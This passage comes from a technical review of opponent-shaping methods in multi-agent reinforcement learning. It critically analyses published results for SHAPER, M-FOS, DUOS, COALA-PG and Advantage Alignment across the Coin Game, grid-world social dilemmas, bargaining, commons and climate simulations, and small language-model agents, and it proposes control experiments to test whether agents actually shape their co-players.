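DUOS finished third of five in Lee and colleagues' Coin Game tournament with a rule that does almost no shaping. In matrix games, DUOS learns how to adjust the probability of cooperating after each outcome. The Coin Game has too many states for that, so its rule chooses one multiplier for each of the nine pick-up states described earlier. After every episode, DUOS changes its policy in the direction

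$$\sum_t w_t\,A_t\,g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction of policy change that would make the action taken at step $t$ more likely, and $A_t$ estimates how much better than expected the rest of the episode went. $w_t$ is the multiplier for the pick-up state at that step, between -1 and 1. If every multiplier is 1, the formula is REINFORCE, a basic learning method that makes an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected.

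The rule could have used a multiplier near 0 to stop DUOS from learning greed just after the co-player had shown restraint, or a negative one to reverse that learning step. But after training, all nine multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00. Lee and colleagues conclude that DUOS learns like a plain learner in this game and does not shape its opponent. They suspect the cause is the form of the rule, which can only rescale an ordinary learning step. The multipliers ended at the top of their permitted range, which suggests that training favoured the fastest ordinary learning the rule allowed.

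DUOS, an ordinary learner, came third, averaging 0.048 per rewarded step against the other entrants, behind SHAPER at 0.334 and M-FOS at 0.194. The naive learner, also an ordinary learner but using PPO and different settings, came fourth at -0.289, and Reciprocator came last at -0.559. When Lee and colleagues left out Reciprocator, DUOS stayed third, but its average fell to -0.087.

The individual pairings show how much of the ranking could come from speed.

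| Pairing | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.411 | -0.447 | -0.036 |
| DUOS and naive learner | 0.230 | -0.216 | 0.014 |
| DUOS and Reciprocator | 0.454 | -0.482 | -0.028 |
| M-FOS and DUOS | 0.097 | -0.119 | -0.022 |
| SHAPER and naive learner | 0.534 | -0.754 | -0.220 |
| SHAPER and DUOS | 0.127 | -0.373 | -0.246 |

In every pairing without SHAPER, including the two not listed, the two players' scores sum to within about 0.05 of zero. The formula at the start of the section gives a sum of zero for two players that ignore colour and differ only in how many coins they collect. DUOS beats the naive learner by the margin expected if it collected about 0.22 more coins a step.

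In SHAPER's pairings, by contrast, the two players' scores add up to a negative number, which means that they took more coins of the wrong colour than of the right one. Speed alone can't cause this, so SHAPER's policy probably depends on colour. This preference is worth investigating because SHAPER gets one point for a coin of either colour. SHAPER may take its co-player's coins to change what the co-player learns, or to keep it from learning at all, but we can't tell which from the tournament scores.

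Testers can check whether ordinary learners also rank highly by entering several with different learning rates and tuning them as carefully as the shapers. If a shaper can't beat the best of them, it has not shown that its additional mechanisms help. For a learned rule such as DUOS, testers can also set all the multipliers to 1 and rerun the same matches.

### The case for keeping the game

These failures limit the conclusions a Coin Game score can support, but the game is still useful for finding faults early because it takes little compute. Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA in two hours on one data-centre graphics processor, and POLA took eight hours. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on consumer cards with 8 GB of memory. Khan and colleagues needed about five days on eight processors to train one shaper in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. Part of that difference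 comes from the training methods, but a researcher who can run dozens of controls in the Coin Game may have enough compute for only a few in a larger environment.

The Coin Game's faults are well documented, and a tester can check for each one with coin counts, a memoryless agent or a few scripted partners. A newer environment may have similar faults that nobody has found yet. If an agent keeps its co-player from collecting coins in the Coin Game, or fails to respond to a defector, a researcher has good reason to fix the agent before running a larger test.

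A larger board doesn't remove every problem. On a 5×5 board, a contested coin reappears in the same cell 1 time in 25, and both players start on the coin's cell 1 time in 625. On an 8×8 board, the figures are 1 in 64 and 1 in 4,096. The players therefore share the coin's cell less often, but this position is even stronger evidence of a defection, because the chance that the game started that way falls faster. Random resets or a restricted view would do more to make memory necessary.

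Adding coins can reduce starvation, because one expert is then less able to clear the board before a beginner reaches anything. Adding cells without adding coins could make starvation worse, because a beginner that moves at random would find coins less often. Every such change also alters the payoffs, so the tester has to measure the scripted players again before comparing scores.

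## Matrix games embedded in grid worlds

In the Coin Game, a player scores as soon as it picks up a coin, so a fast collector can win without influencing anyone. Players in the "in the Matrix" games instead gather tokens, and earn reward only when they meet and play a matrix game in which their tokens determine their moves. Khan and colleagues tested shapers on "IPD in the Matrix", based on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and "IMP in the Matrix", based on iterated Matching Pennies.

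### How a round works

In IPD in the Matrix, the board has cooperate tokens and defect tokens. A round has five stages:

1. The players walk around and pick up tokens. Each sees only a limited area in front of it and knows only its own inventory.
2. A player changes colour when it picks up its first token, which shows that it is ready to interact.
3. Once both players are ready, either can fire an "interaction beam" at the area in front of it. If the beam hits the other player, the two play the matrix game once.
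4. Each inventory acts as a mixed strategy. A player whose tokens are one quarter cooperate tokens cooperates with probability 0.25.
5. Both players freeze for five steps and see each other's inventories. They then restart from new positions with nothing in hand, and the tokens return to their places.

An episode lasts 128 steps, enough for several rounds. Cooperation takes a sequence of actions, because a player that picks up a cooperate token may still add three defect tokens before it interacts. To reciprocate, a player must watch what its partner collects or remember the inventory it saw during the freeze.

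### From tokens to payoffs

Suppose the shaper holds one cooperate token and three defect tokens, and the co-player holds two of each. The shaper then cooperates with probability 0.25 and the co-player with probability 0.5. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the matrix game, their rewards are:

| Outcome | Probability | Shaper | Co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.125 | -1 | -1 |
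| Only the shaper cooperates | 0.125 | -3 | 0 |
| Only the co-player cooperates | 0.375 | 0 | -3 |
| Both defect | 0.375 | -2 | -2 |
| **Expected reward** | | **-1.25** | **-2.00** |

If $x$ is the share of cooperate tokens in the shaper's inventory and $y$ is the share in the co-player's, the shaper's expected reward simplifies to

$$R_{\text{shaper}}=-2-x+2y .$$

The shaper does best in a single round by carrying only defect tokens, whatever the co-player holds. It gains twice as much when the co-player's share of cooperate tokens rises as it loses when its own share rises by the same amount.

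These payoffs are only illustrative. Khan and colleagues don't list the payoffs for their grid version, but they report positive scores, so at least one payoff must be positive. The code library they used, ucl-dark's *Pax*, lets users set the payoffs in most of its games. The original environment, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), gives 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 0 for cooperating alone and 1 for mutual defection. With those payoffs, the inventories above would give the shaper 2.625 and the co-player 1.375.

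The sign of the payoffs matters more in the grid world than in a matrix game. Adding 3 to every payoff in a matrix game leaves the best policy unchanged, because the players receive a payoff on every step whatever they do. In the grid world, a player that stays away from its partner earns 0. With the illustrative payoffs, no meeting could earn it more than that, so a learner would have an incentive to avoid its partner. A tester who copies a payoff table from a matrix game should therefore check that mutual defection gives a higher payoff than not interacting.

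Implementations can also differ in how they calculate rewards. *Melting Pot 2.0* gives each player its expected payoff, as in the last row of the table. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a version that determines the rewards for each interaction by drawing one token at random from the players' inventories. In the example, a draw from each inventory would give the same rewards on average, but the shaper's reward from a single meeting could be anything from -3 to 0, so a learner would need more meetings to discover which inventory works best.

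### The original and the version for shaping

The in-the-Matrix games belong to Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. Khan and colleagues wrote their own version because training a shaper requires running many copies of a game in parallel, which Melting Pot's code doesn't support. They chose the largest board they could still train their agents on.

| Feature | *Melting Pot 2.0*, two-player version | Khan and colleagues |
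|---|---|---|
| Board | 23×15, with walls | 8×8, no walls |
| Token positions | Fixed | Random in each episode |
| Input to the agent | Image pixels | Contents of the grid cells |
| Starting inventory | One token of each kind | Empty |
| Episode length | At least 1,000 steps, then a 10% chance of ending every 100 steps | 128 steps |

The starting inventory affects how easily a player can commit to a strategy. In the original, a player that has collected $n$ cooperate tokens and nothing else cooperates with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so one token gives 67% and eight give 90%. Khan and colleagues changed the starting inventory so that a single token is enough for pure cooperation or pure defection.

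Players can also see a larger share of the smaller board. According to the documentation for *The Matrix*, an independent port of the Melting Pot game, each player receives a 40×40-pixel image, while an image of the whole board is 184×120 pixels. That works out at eight pixels per cell, so a player sees 5×5 cells, or 7% of the board. The same view would cover 39% of an 8×8 board.

Tokens also behave differently in the port. After a player takes a token, it stays gone for 10 steps and then has a 2% chance of regrowing on each step, so it returns after about 60 steps on average. Players can also destroy a token by hitting it three times with the beam. Khan and colleagues mention neither rule, and their tokens return when a round ends. This difference will matter for SHAPER's strategy, which depends on clearing tokens from the board.

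Melting Pot's rules changed between releases, so the name alone doesn't identify them. Under the default rules in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), players started with no tokens. After an interaction, the player with the smaller reward lost its inventory and left the game for 200 steps, while the winner kept its tokens. A defector that met a cooperator could therefore go straight on to another opponent, if there was one. In the 2022 two-player version, both players lose their tokens and return after five steps. ucl-dark has also renamed its version STORM, so papers that use different names may be describing closely related games.

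Melting Pot also supplies ten test scenarios for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with partners that include tit-for-tat players and players that defect permanently after one or two betrayals. In two of the scenarios, the partner starts by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat if the other player punishes it. An agent that triggers this switch has changed its partner's behaviour, but this doesn't count as shaping because the response was built into the partner before the game began. These partners would be more useful after a shaping trial, to test how the co-player now treats players other than the shaper.

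### Why token positions have to vary

Khan and colleagues warn that restricting an agent's view of the board isn't enough to make memory necessary. The restriction is meant to force the agent to remember what it can't currently see. They cite the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of cooperative battle games, as a large environment with hidden information that agents can solve without memory because it has too little randomness. They report similar evidence from IPD in the Matrix.

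Fixed token positions make memory less necessary in two ways. First, if the defect tokens are always in the same cells, an agent can learn a route to them during training and doesn't need to have seen them. Second, an agent that finds an empty cell where a defect token always starts, and doesn't have that token itself, can infer that its partner took it. The Coin Game has the same weakness when a board reveals an earlier pick-up.

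If token positions are random, an empty cell may never have held a token. However, the positions stay the same for the rest of the episode, so an agent with memory can learn the layout in the first round and tell which tokens are missing in later ones.

Randomising the positions did not make memory essential to a high score. Against a naive learner in the randomised game, the memoryless Good Shepherd scored slightly higher than M-FOS, which has two recurrent networks. SHAPER scored higher still. Its memory may explain the lead, but Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER with its memory cleared only in the matrix games. Network size may also contribute, since SHAPER has 21,896 parameters here and the Good Shepherd has 3,892. Running SHAPER in the grid world with its memory cleared after every episode, and then after every step, would show how much of its lead comes from context across episodes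 and how much from history within them.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* includes a version that hides the partner's position, so agents can't react to what their partner does. Retraining a shaper in such a version would be another useful check, because a shaper that scored just as well would not need to watch its co-player move.

### SHAPER's results

Khan and colleagues released their results in 2023 and published them in 2024. The table gives the average reward per episode in IPD in the Matrix over 100 runs against naive learners.

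| Agent facing a naive learner | Agent | Co-player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 | 43.93 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 40.51 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 | 39.37 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 | 14.70 |
| Fully trained naive learner, policy fixed | 6.33 | 6.96 | 13.29 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |

SHAPER earns the highest individual and joint rewards, and its co-player earns almost four times as much as a naive learner does with another naive learner. In the sampled matrix game, by contrast, SHAPER left its co-player worse off than constant defection would have. How a shaper treats its co-player in one environment is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat it in another.

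The co-players of M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned more than the shapers. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, a player can outscore its partner only by cooperating less, so the shapers must have cooperated more than their co-players. The shapers still earned nearly three times as much as a naive learner. The training method mattered at least as much as the agent's design, since M-FOS earned twice as much with evolution strategies as with PPO.

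The starvation problem from the Coin Game seems less serious here. A new learner earned 6.96 beside a fully trained naive learner, so an expert partner did not stop it from learning. The rules help because a shaper earns nothing until both players have a token, which, as Khan and colleagues point out, gives it an incentive to speed up its co-player's learning.

The medians support SHAPER's lead but cast doubt on some of the other figures. SHAPER's median is 22.29, close to its mean, but M-FOS's median is 10.47, about five points below its mean. The Good Shepherd's co-player has a mean of 24.35 and a median of 6.84. The printed standard deviations are all below 1.4, which is too small for gaps of that size. The Coin Game results have the same problem.

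In IMP in the Matrix, the effects were tiny. SHAPER earned 0.14 per episode and M-FOS 0.11, although one perfectly matched interaction should yield 1. SHAPER's score therefore equals about one clear win every seven episodes. Two naive learners, which should average 0, scored -0.10 and 0.10, so scores nearly as far from 0 occurred with no shaper present. The Good Shepherd scored 0.00 with no variation. If payoffs are calculated as expected values, a player can guarantee that score by always carrying one token of each kind or by never interacting.

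Training SHAPER took five days on eight graphics processors. The training ran for 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidates, with 64,000 steps in each trial, for a total of 64 billion steps, not counting the parallel copies of each game.

### More cooperation or more meetings

Reward per episode depends on both how often the players meet and what they carry. According to Khan and colleagues, about 10% of the tokens that independent naive learners collect are cooperate tokens. With Melting Pot's payoffs, two such players would earn 1.29 each per meeting and would need about four meetings to reach 5.56. SHAPER and its co-player earn 43.93 between them, so they must meet at least seven times, since even perfect cooperation gives a pair only 6 per meeting.

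If the payoffs resembled Melting Pot's, cooperation alone can't explain the fourfold rise in reward, and the agents must also have met at least 1.7 times as often. Some of the apparent benefit of cooperation may therefore come from the agents getting better at finding each other. Papers should report both the number of meetings per episode and the average reward per meeting, because each can rise without the other.

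### Teaching the co-player or clearing the board

According to Khan and colleagues, SHAPER gets its results by leaving its co-player mostly cooperate tokens. In the first 20 episodes of a trial, it picks up about 3.5 tokens per round, which they describe as almost all the tokens on the board, and it prioritizes defect tokens. The co-player collects what remains, interacts and receives some reward, which reinforces cooperation. By the end of the trial, cooperate tokens make up about 40% of SHAPER's inventory and 60% of the co-player's.

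An agent that controls what a naive learner can try can reasonably be said to shape it, because the learner learns from what it has tried. The definition of opponent shaping does not require the influence to work through reward and punishment. For example, a parent who keeps only fruit in the house influences a child's eating habits by limiting the options, without rewarding or punishing the child's choices.

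SHAPER's behaviour also looks like an investment. One token is enough to interact, and collecting more takes time that could go towards the next meeting. Naive learners collect only about 1.5 tokens per round. SHAPER also carries cooperate tokens, which lowers its own payoff in that round and raises the co-player's. An agent maximising only its current-round payoff would have no reason to collect cooperate tokens, unless they were in its way.

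But taking the defect tokens increases a player's reward immediately, even if the co-player never learns. With Melting Pot's payoffs, a player that carries only defect tokens gets 1 from a partner who does the same, and 5 from a partner who could find only cooperate tokens. An agent could discover this strategy by playing against partners that move at random. It requires no model of learning and little memory, since the agent can take whatever defect tokens it sees. The memoryless Good Shepherd achieved nearly two thirds of SHAPER's gain over a naive learner, although Khan and colleagues don't say whether it also took all the defect tokens.

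SHAPER also keeps collecting tokens after the co-player has had time to learn, taking about 3.0 per round at the end compared with 3.5 at the start. Khan and colleagues illustrate an example round in which the two players together collect three cooperate and three defect tokens. If that is the whole supply, SHAPER's final inventory of about 1.2 cooperate and 1.8 defect tokens leaves about 1.8 cooperate and 1.2 defect tokens for the co-player. A co-player that took all the remaining tokens, regardless of kind, would then collect 60% cooperate tokens, which is the published figure.

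This calculation is only suggestive. The number of tokens on the board is a guess based on one example, and the published shares are hard to reconcile with the rewards. If SHAPER cooperated 20 percentage points less than its co-player in an average meeting, it should have outscored the co-player by at least 7 points per episode under Melting Pot's payoffs, but it led by only 0.95. This may be because the shares give equal weight to runs with few meetings and runs with many, while the rewards do not.

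An ordinary naive learner comes to strongly prefer defect tokens. If SHAPER's co-player instead took tokens indiscriminately, SHAPER would still have influenced its learning by keeping that preference from forming. This is a weaker influence than teaching the co-player to choose cooperation when it could defect, and the published results don't distinguish between the two.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

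The simplest test is to let the co-player choose freely between the two kinds of token. A tester would freeze copies of the co-player at several points in the trial, perhaps after 0, 20, 100 and 500 episodes, so that further learning could not change their behavior during the test. Each copy would then play on a board with equal numbers of both tokens, beside a scripted partner that holds one token and leaves the rest alone. The tester would record which kind the copy takes when both are equally close.

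A preference for cooperate tokens would show that the co-player had learned something that lasts after SHAPER has gone. It would not show whether SHAPER's own behaviour or the shortage of defect tokens had caused it. For that, the tester needs co-players from four kinds of trial:

| Trial | Partner | Defect tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | SHAPER | Scarce, because SHAPER takes them |
| Refilled board | SHAPER | Plentiful, because each one reappears elsewhere |
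| Vanishing tokens | Naive learner | Scarce, because the game removes them at the rate SHAPER did |
| Control | Naive learner | Plentiful |

If co-players from the standard and vanishing-token trials prefer cooperate tokens equally strongly, and those from the other trials don't, the shortage caused the preference. SHAPER would still have influenced its co-player's learning, but a change to the game could have had the same effect. If the preference also appears after trials on the refilled board, SHAPER must be influencing the co-player in some other way, most likely through the rewards it gives when they meet. If every co-player takes defect tokens as soon as it can reach them, SHAPER has only restricted the co-players' options.

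The test needs fairly little compute because it can reuse a trained SHAPER, and only the naive learners have to learn. The refilled board may need more, because SHAPER has never trained on one and might spend the whole episode chasing tokens that keep coming back. A poor result there would justify another five days of training before the tester drew a conclusion.

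## Larger social dilemmas and games between language models

Since 2024, researchers have tried shaping methods in games beyond the prisoner's dilemma and its grid-world versions. Some have more players or a shared resource that the players can exhaust, and others use language models as learners. These games include problems that a two-action payoff table can't represent. However, few of the experiments track how a co-player's policy changes, so most show more about how well agents perform than about whether one agent influenced another's learning.

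### Cleaning a shared river

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues tested their shaping method, COALA-PG, in CleanUp-lite, a simplified two-player version of a Melting Pot game (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024). The board is a 5×4 grid with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. A player earns 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples grow only when the river is fairly clean.

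On each step, a patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35. An apple then appears with probability $1-P/3$, where $P$ is the number of dirt patches. No apples appear when there are three or more patches. Players pick apples and remove dirt by walking onto them. A player can also "zap" a partner up to two cells away. A zap works nine times in ten and freezes the partner for five steps. Both players see the whole board.

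The river starts with three patches of dirt and the orchard starts empty, so someone has to clean before anyone can score. About 22 new patches appear in a 64-step episode if the players keep clearing space for them. Cooperating therefore requires players to cross the board repeatedly, so it can't be identified from a single move.

The incentives are closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. A player's best reply is to clean if its partner never does, since otherwise it earns nothing, and to stay in the orchard if its partner always cleans. A shaper could therefore score well by harvesting throughout the trial and leaving the naive learner to discover that it must clean. This would influence the learner without requiring memory or any response to the learner's progress. A scripted player that only harvests would be a useful addition to Meulemans and colleagues' comparison of COALA-PG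 with other training methods.

COALA-PG differs from those methods in how it treats batches. The co-player in this test, a naive learner, updates on 32 or more parallel games at once. With 32 games, the shaper's action in one game changes the co-player's next policy only about a thirty-second as much as it would if that were the only game. But the co-player then uses the new policy in all 32 games, so the small change affects the shaper's reward 32 times over. COALA-PG corrects the M-FOS update, which, according to Meulemans and colleagues, gives the current episode 32 times too much weight relative to later ones, so that the agent learns to take immediate gains.

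In the first experiment, the shaper trained only against naive learners, in trials of 100 episodes, and each learner started from one of ten fixed policies. In the second, three shapers trained against naive learners three quarters of the time and against one another the rest of the time, in trials of five episodes. An untrained learner would have needed too many episodes, so each naive learner began as a copy of one of the shapers. This avoids the starvation seen in the Coin Game, but the copy might cooperate from the first episode only because the original shaper already did.

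Against naive learners, COALA-PG earned higher returns than the other methods over five runs. Meulemans and colleagues also tracked zapping and cleaning through a trial, which is better evidence of shaping than the returns are. Shaping made the naive co-players zap less. The shaper also exploited them, since they cleaned significantly more than it did, but they still earned more on average than naive learners that faced the other methods.

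These measures leave some doubt. A zap works only within two cells, so a shaper can avoid being frozen by keeping its distance, even if the co-player's policy hasn't changed. Meulemans and colleagues also plot the absolute difference in cleaning time between the players, which doesn't show which player cleaned more. Testers could resolve both problems with fixed copies of the co-player's policy, as proposed earlier for SHAPER.

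COALA-PG also provides the clearest sign so far of the late betrayal that trial-based scoring encourages. In a sampled prisoner's dilemma with 20 episodes of 10 steps, there was little defection early in the trial, but the shaper exploited its co-player towards the end. Longer trials would show whether this happened because the trial was nearly over or because the co-player had become exploitable.

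In the same prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with one another only if the training pool also contained naive learners. A paper that reports cooperation between shapers should therefore list all the partners those shapers trained with.

### Bargaining over items

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025) introduces a method that needs neither repeated trials nor simulated updates of the co-player. It works with advantages, which measure how much better than expected an action turned out. Write $A^1_t$ for the agent's advantage at step $t$ and $A^2_t$ for the co-player's. The agent learns from

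$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If the game has gone better than expected for the agent so far, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent learns to favour actions that benefit the co-player. If the game has gone badly, it learns to favour actions that harm the co-player.

The formula directly rewards the agent for reciprocating. Agents trained this way play something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, which shows that the training worked but not that either agent changed what the other learned. The method also needs an estimate of the co-player's advantage, which requires knowing its rewards.

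The first of the paper's two larger tests is a negotiation game. In the original version, two agents take turns proposing how to divide some items, and each knows only its own valuation of them. The modified version makes the values public, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have information that ordinary learners lack. Both agents now bid at the same time, from 0 to 5 for each item, and an agent that values an item at $v$ and bids $p$ against a rival bid of $q$ receives

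$$\frac{p\,v}{\max(5,\;p+q)} .$$

For each item, one agent's value is 5 and the other's is 1. Both do well if each bids only for the items it values highly, but each can gain a little by bidding 5 for everything. The table gives average returns over 16-round episodes, from the version of the paper submitted for review. The PPO agents are naive learners, and the shared-reward agents learn from the sum of both players' rewards.

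| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, always cooperate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always defect, always cooperate | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Always defect, always defect | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PPO, PPO | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shared-reward PPO, shared-reward PPO | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shared-reward PPO, PPO | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Advantage Alignment, always cooperate | 0.44 | 0.39 |
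| Advantage Alignment, always defect | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The reward formula, divided by 5, gives the top three rows if a cooperator bids 0 for items it values less. The paper describes a bid of 1 for these items, which would give two cooperators 0.43 each instead of 0.50.

The dilemma is mild, but PPO agents still learned to defect. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.05 and lowers its partner's by 0.25, a ratio of one to five, compared with one to two in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns more than defecting whenever the discount factor is above 0.2, compared with 0.5 in that prisoner's dilemma.

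The paper concludes that Advantage Alignment solves this dilemma, but a pair of its agents scored only 0.35, a quarter of the way from mutual defection (0.30) to full cooperation (0.50). Poor bidding may explain part of the shortfall. Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent would score at least 0.50 by bidding 5 for every item it values highly, whatever it bid for the rest. The Advantage Alignment agent scored 0.44, so it must sometimes have bid less than 5 for items it valued highly, which doesn't help the cooperator. The shared-reward agents had no incentive to defect and still reached only 0.36, so the game's continuous bids may be hard to learn in general.

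The evidence for resistance to exploitation is stronger. Against constant defection, Advantage Alignment scored 0.28, close to the 0.30 that another defector would get. The shared-reward agents lost more to PPO. But all the agents had finished training, as in LOQA's tests, so the scores can't show any effect on learning.

### Harvesting a shared orchard

In Commons Harvest, the paper's other large test, seven agents share six bushes and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple is more likely to regrow if other apples remain nearby, and it never regrows if none do. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if they all do, they can wipe out the apples for good. An agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, so it has to remember which agents have overeaten.

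In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent play alongside two "exploiter" agents. The score is the five copies' average return, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a Melting Pot baseline agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, well ahead of every baseline, including PPO with shared rewards. In one evaluation scenario, its group kept two bushes alive longer than the PPO groups did.

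The score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, which the rules of the Melting Pot contest allow. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a researcher who trains the method once should expect a lower score. Attempts to reproduce Advantage Alignment have also failed (see the section on tournaments).

The score also can't show why the five copies do well. They may punish overharvesting, or they may have learned to leave the last apples on a bush whatever anyone else does. A tester could distinguish these explanations by replacing the exploiters with restrained partners and checking whether the trained agents harvest differently. This would test for reciprocity but not for shaping, because the agents are no longer learning.

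### A climate simulation that isn't always a dilemma

InvestESG is a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk over 100 years. By default, five companies decide each year what share of their capital to spend on mitigation, and three investors choose which companies to fund. Three kinds of disaster can occur: heat, heavy rain and drought. Each has a yearly probability of

$$\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}+P_0 ,$$

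where $t$ is the year, $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, and $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $P_0$ are constants. Mitigation reduces the spender's own capital immediately but lowers the risk for every company.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, first checked whether their investment environment is a social dilemma. They used the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total return divided by the total return in the worst equilibrium. It equals 1 when selfish play does not reduce the group's total return. With the default settings, they found a value close to 1. Investors barely changed the outcome even when their environmental incentives were so strong that they effectively ignored profit.

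The explanation is that the companies face a dilemma only if spending on mitigation benefits the group but loses money for the company that spends. Suppose a company spends 1 and saves each of the five companies 0.4 in expected damage. It loses 0.6, but the five together gain 1. If each company saved only 0.1, the spending would be a waste even for the group. If each saved 1.5, even a selfish company would spend the money.

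Duque and colleagues therefore multiplied $\lambda$, the effectiveness of mitigation, by a factor $\alpha$. With one company and one investor, mitigation rose sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 30. In the full simulation, they found a dilemma at $\alpha=70$ and used that setting to test Advantage Alignment. Agents trained with it produced the highest total wealth and spent significantly less on mitigation than the PPO agents. One likely reason is that once $\lambda U_t$ is large, further spending hardly lowers the risk.

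The simulation adds unequal roles, continuous choices and consequences that may arrive decades later. But its designers calibrated the effectiveness of mitigation to climate projections in which limiting warming to 1.5°C requires spending 2.3 trillion a year. At $\alpha=70$, each unit of spending has 70 times its calibrated effect, so the results are about a hypothetical world and give little guidance on real investment.

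Wealth, risk and total spending are also weak evidence of influence because they describe the group as a whole, and wealth could rise simply because each agent learned to mitigate at the right time. To show shaping, a tester could train one company with Advantage Alignment and the rest with PPO, then compare how much the PPO companies spend with what they spend when all companies use PPO.

The check on the incentives, which compares agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's total reward, is worth copying in any new environment. If both groups end up with the same total reward, either the game is not a dilemma or the training method can't reach the better outcome, and the environment isn't yet ready for testing cooperation.

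### Gifts that the other agent can't see

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study help that its recipient doesn't notice. In their Manitokan task, two agents on a 4×4 grid each have a locked door, and they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 once both doors are open. To earn this shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the 3×3 cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it. Episodes last at most 150 steps.

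The game isn't a social dilemma, because an agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key and earns an extra point if its partner then opens the other door. The game is hard because the agent must connect this reward to having dropped the key many steps earlier, and the reward comes only if its partner has also learned what to do.

Nine learning algorithms all opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. When Malenfant and Richards gave the agents their own last action as an extra input, plain policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policy directly towards actions that brought more reward, began to succeed, though their results varied widely. Part of the problem was therefore that the agents' observations didn't show them dropping the key.

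They then added a correction to the learning rule, inspired by LOLA. The most reliable version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, but the agent must know which part of its reward is shared. Two versions of LOLA, which use the partner's policy, reached a similar median success rate by the end of training but were much less stable. Over the whole run, their median success was lower than the plain learners'.

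The task is therefore a limited test of awareness of a co-player's learning. LOLA's results suggest that differentiating through a partner's update helps little when the partner's contribution is so hard to trace. But the best method doesn't model the partner's learning, and the success rate can't show whether one agent changed what the other learned, because both have to learn for the pair to succeed.

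In another experiment, which comes closer to a shaping test, Malenfant and Richards paired a self-correcting agent with a plain learner. The pair succeeded later and less often than two self-correcting agents, but its results were similarly stable. A tester could build on this by counting how often the plain learner drops the key after using it, both with a self-correcting partner and with another plain learner.

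### Large models in small games

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* replaces the usual small networks with gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters. The agents play the familiar iterated prisoner's dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt, along with a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds.

Each player receives a prompt with the number of players, the available actions and the payoffs, followed by the last joint action. It answers with a single token, such as C or D, and is penalized for any other answer. The naive learner updates by PPO after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of a trial. The shaper's prompt also lists how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

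The naive learner observes only the last joint action, so despite its size it plays a memory-one policy. This makes influence unusually easy to track, because a tester could measure the model's five probabilities after every update by giving it five prompts.

The outcome counts give the shaper limited context. They add up to the number of valid rounds played, so the shaper can tell when the trial is nearly over and could defect near the end. But they omit the order of events. If the shaper has always cooperated, a co-player that cooperated for 40 rounds and then defected for 40 produces the same counts as one that did the reverse, although the shaper should treat them very differently.

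After training, each pair plays 100 games of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners end in mutual defection and earn a payoff of 1 per round. The paper reports that shapers instead exploit their co-players in the prisoner's dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken, and lead co-players towards mutual benefit in the cooperative games. The naive pairs serve as a control, so these results are more convincing than a high score alone.

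Chicken needs more runs than the other games. Each pair of naive learners settles on one of the game's two equilibria, so either player may end up with the advantage without any shaping. If both equilibria are equally likely, a naive learner would win all five runs about 3% of the time and at least four about 19% of the time. Five runs are therefore just enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for a perfect record, but not for a record with one loss.

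The main evaluation also pairs each shaper with the co-player it trained with. The 100 games measure the outcome of that training precisely, but they don't show how quickly the shaper could influence a new co-player. To measure that, a tester would have to start a new co-player, let it update during the evaluation and record its five probabilities as it learns.

The agents are much larger than those in earlier tests, but the games are still small. The players can't send messages, make promises or reason in writing before they choose, and cooperation is still a single labelled action. The labels may help the agents, since a language model's training data probably includes a lot about games in which players choose between C and D. Repeating the experiment with neutral labels would test how much the agents rely on that data. The results show that shaping by trial and error can work when the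 learner is a small language model, but not how it would work in conversation or in a long task.

### Co-players that learn within an episode

The naive learners in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* observe only the last joint action. A language model with the full history of the game in its prompt could also adapt without parameter updates, as Weis and colleagues' sequence models do.

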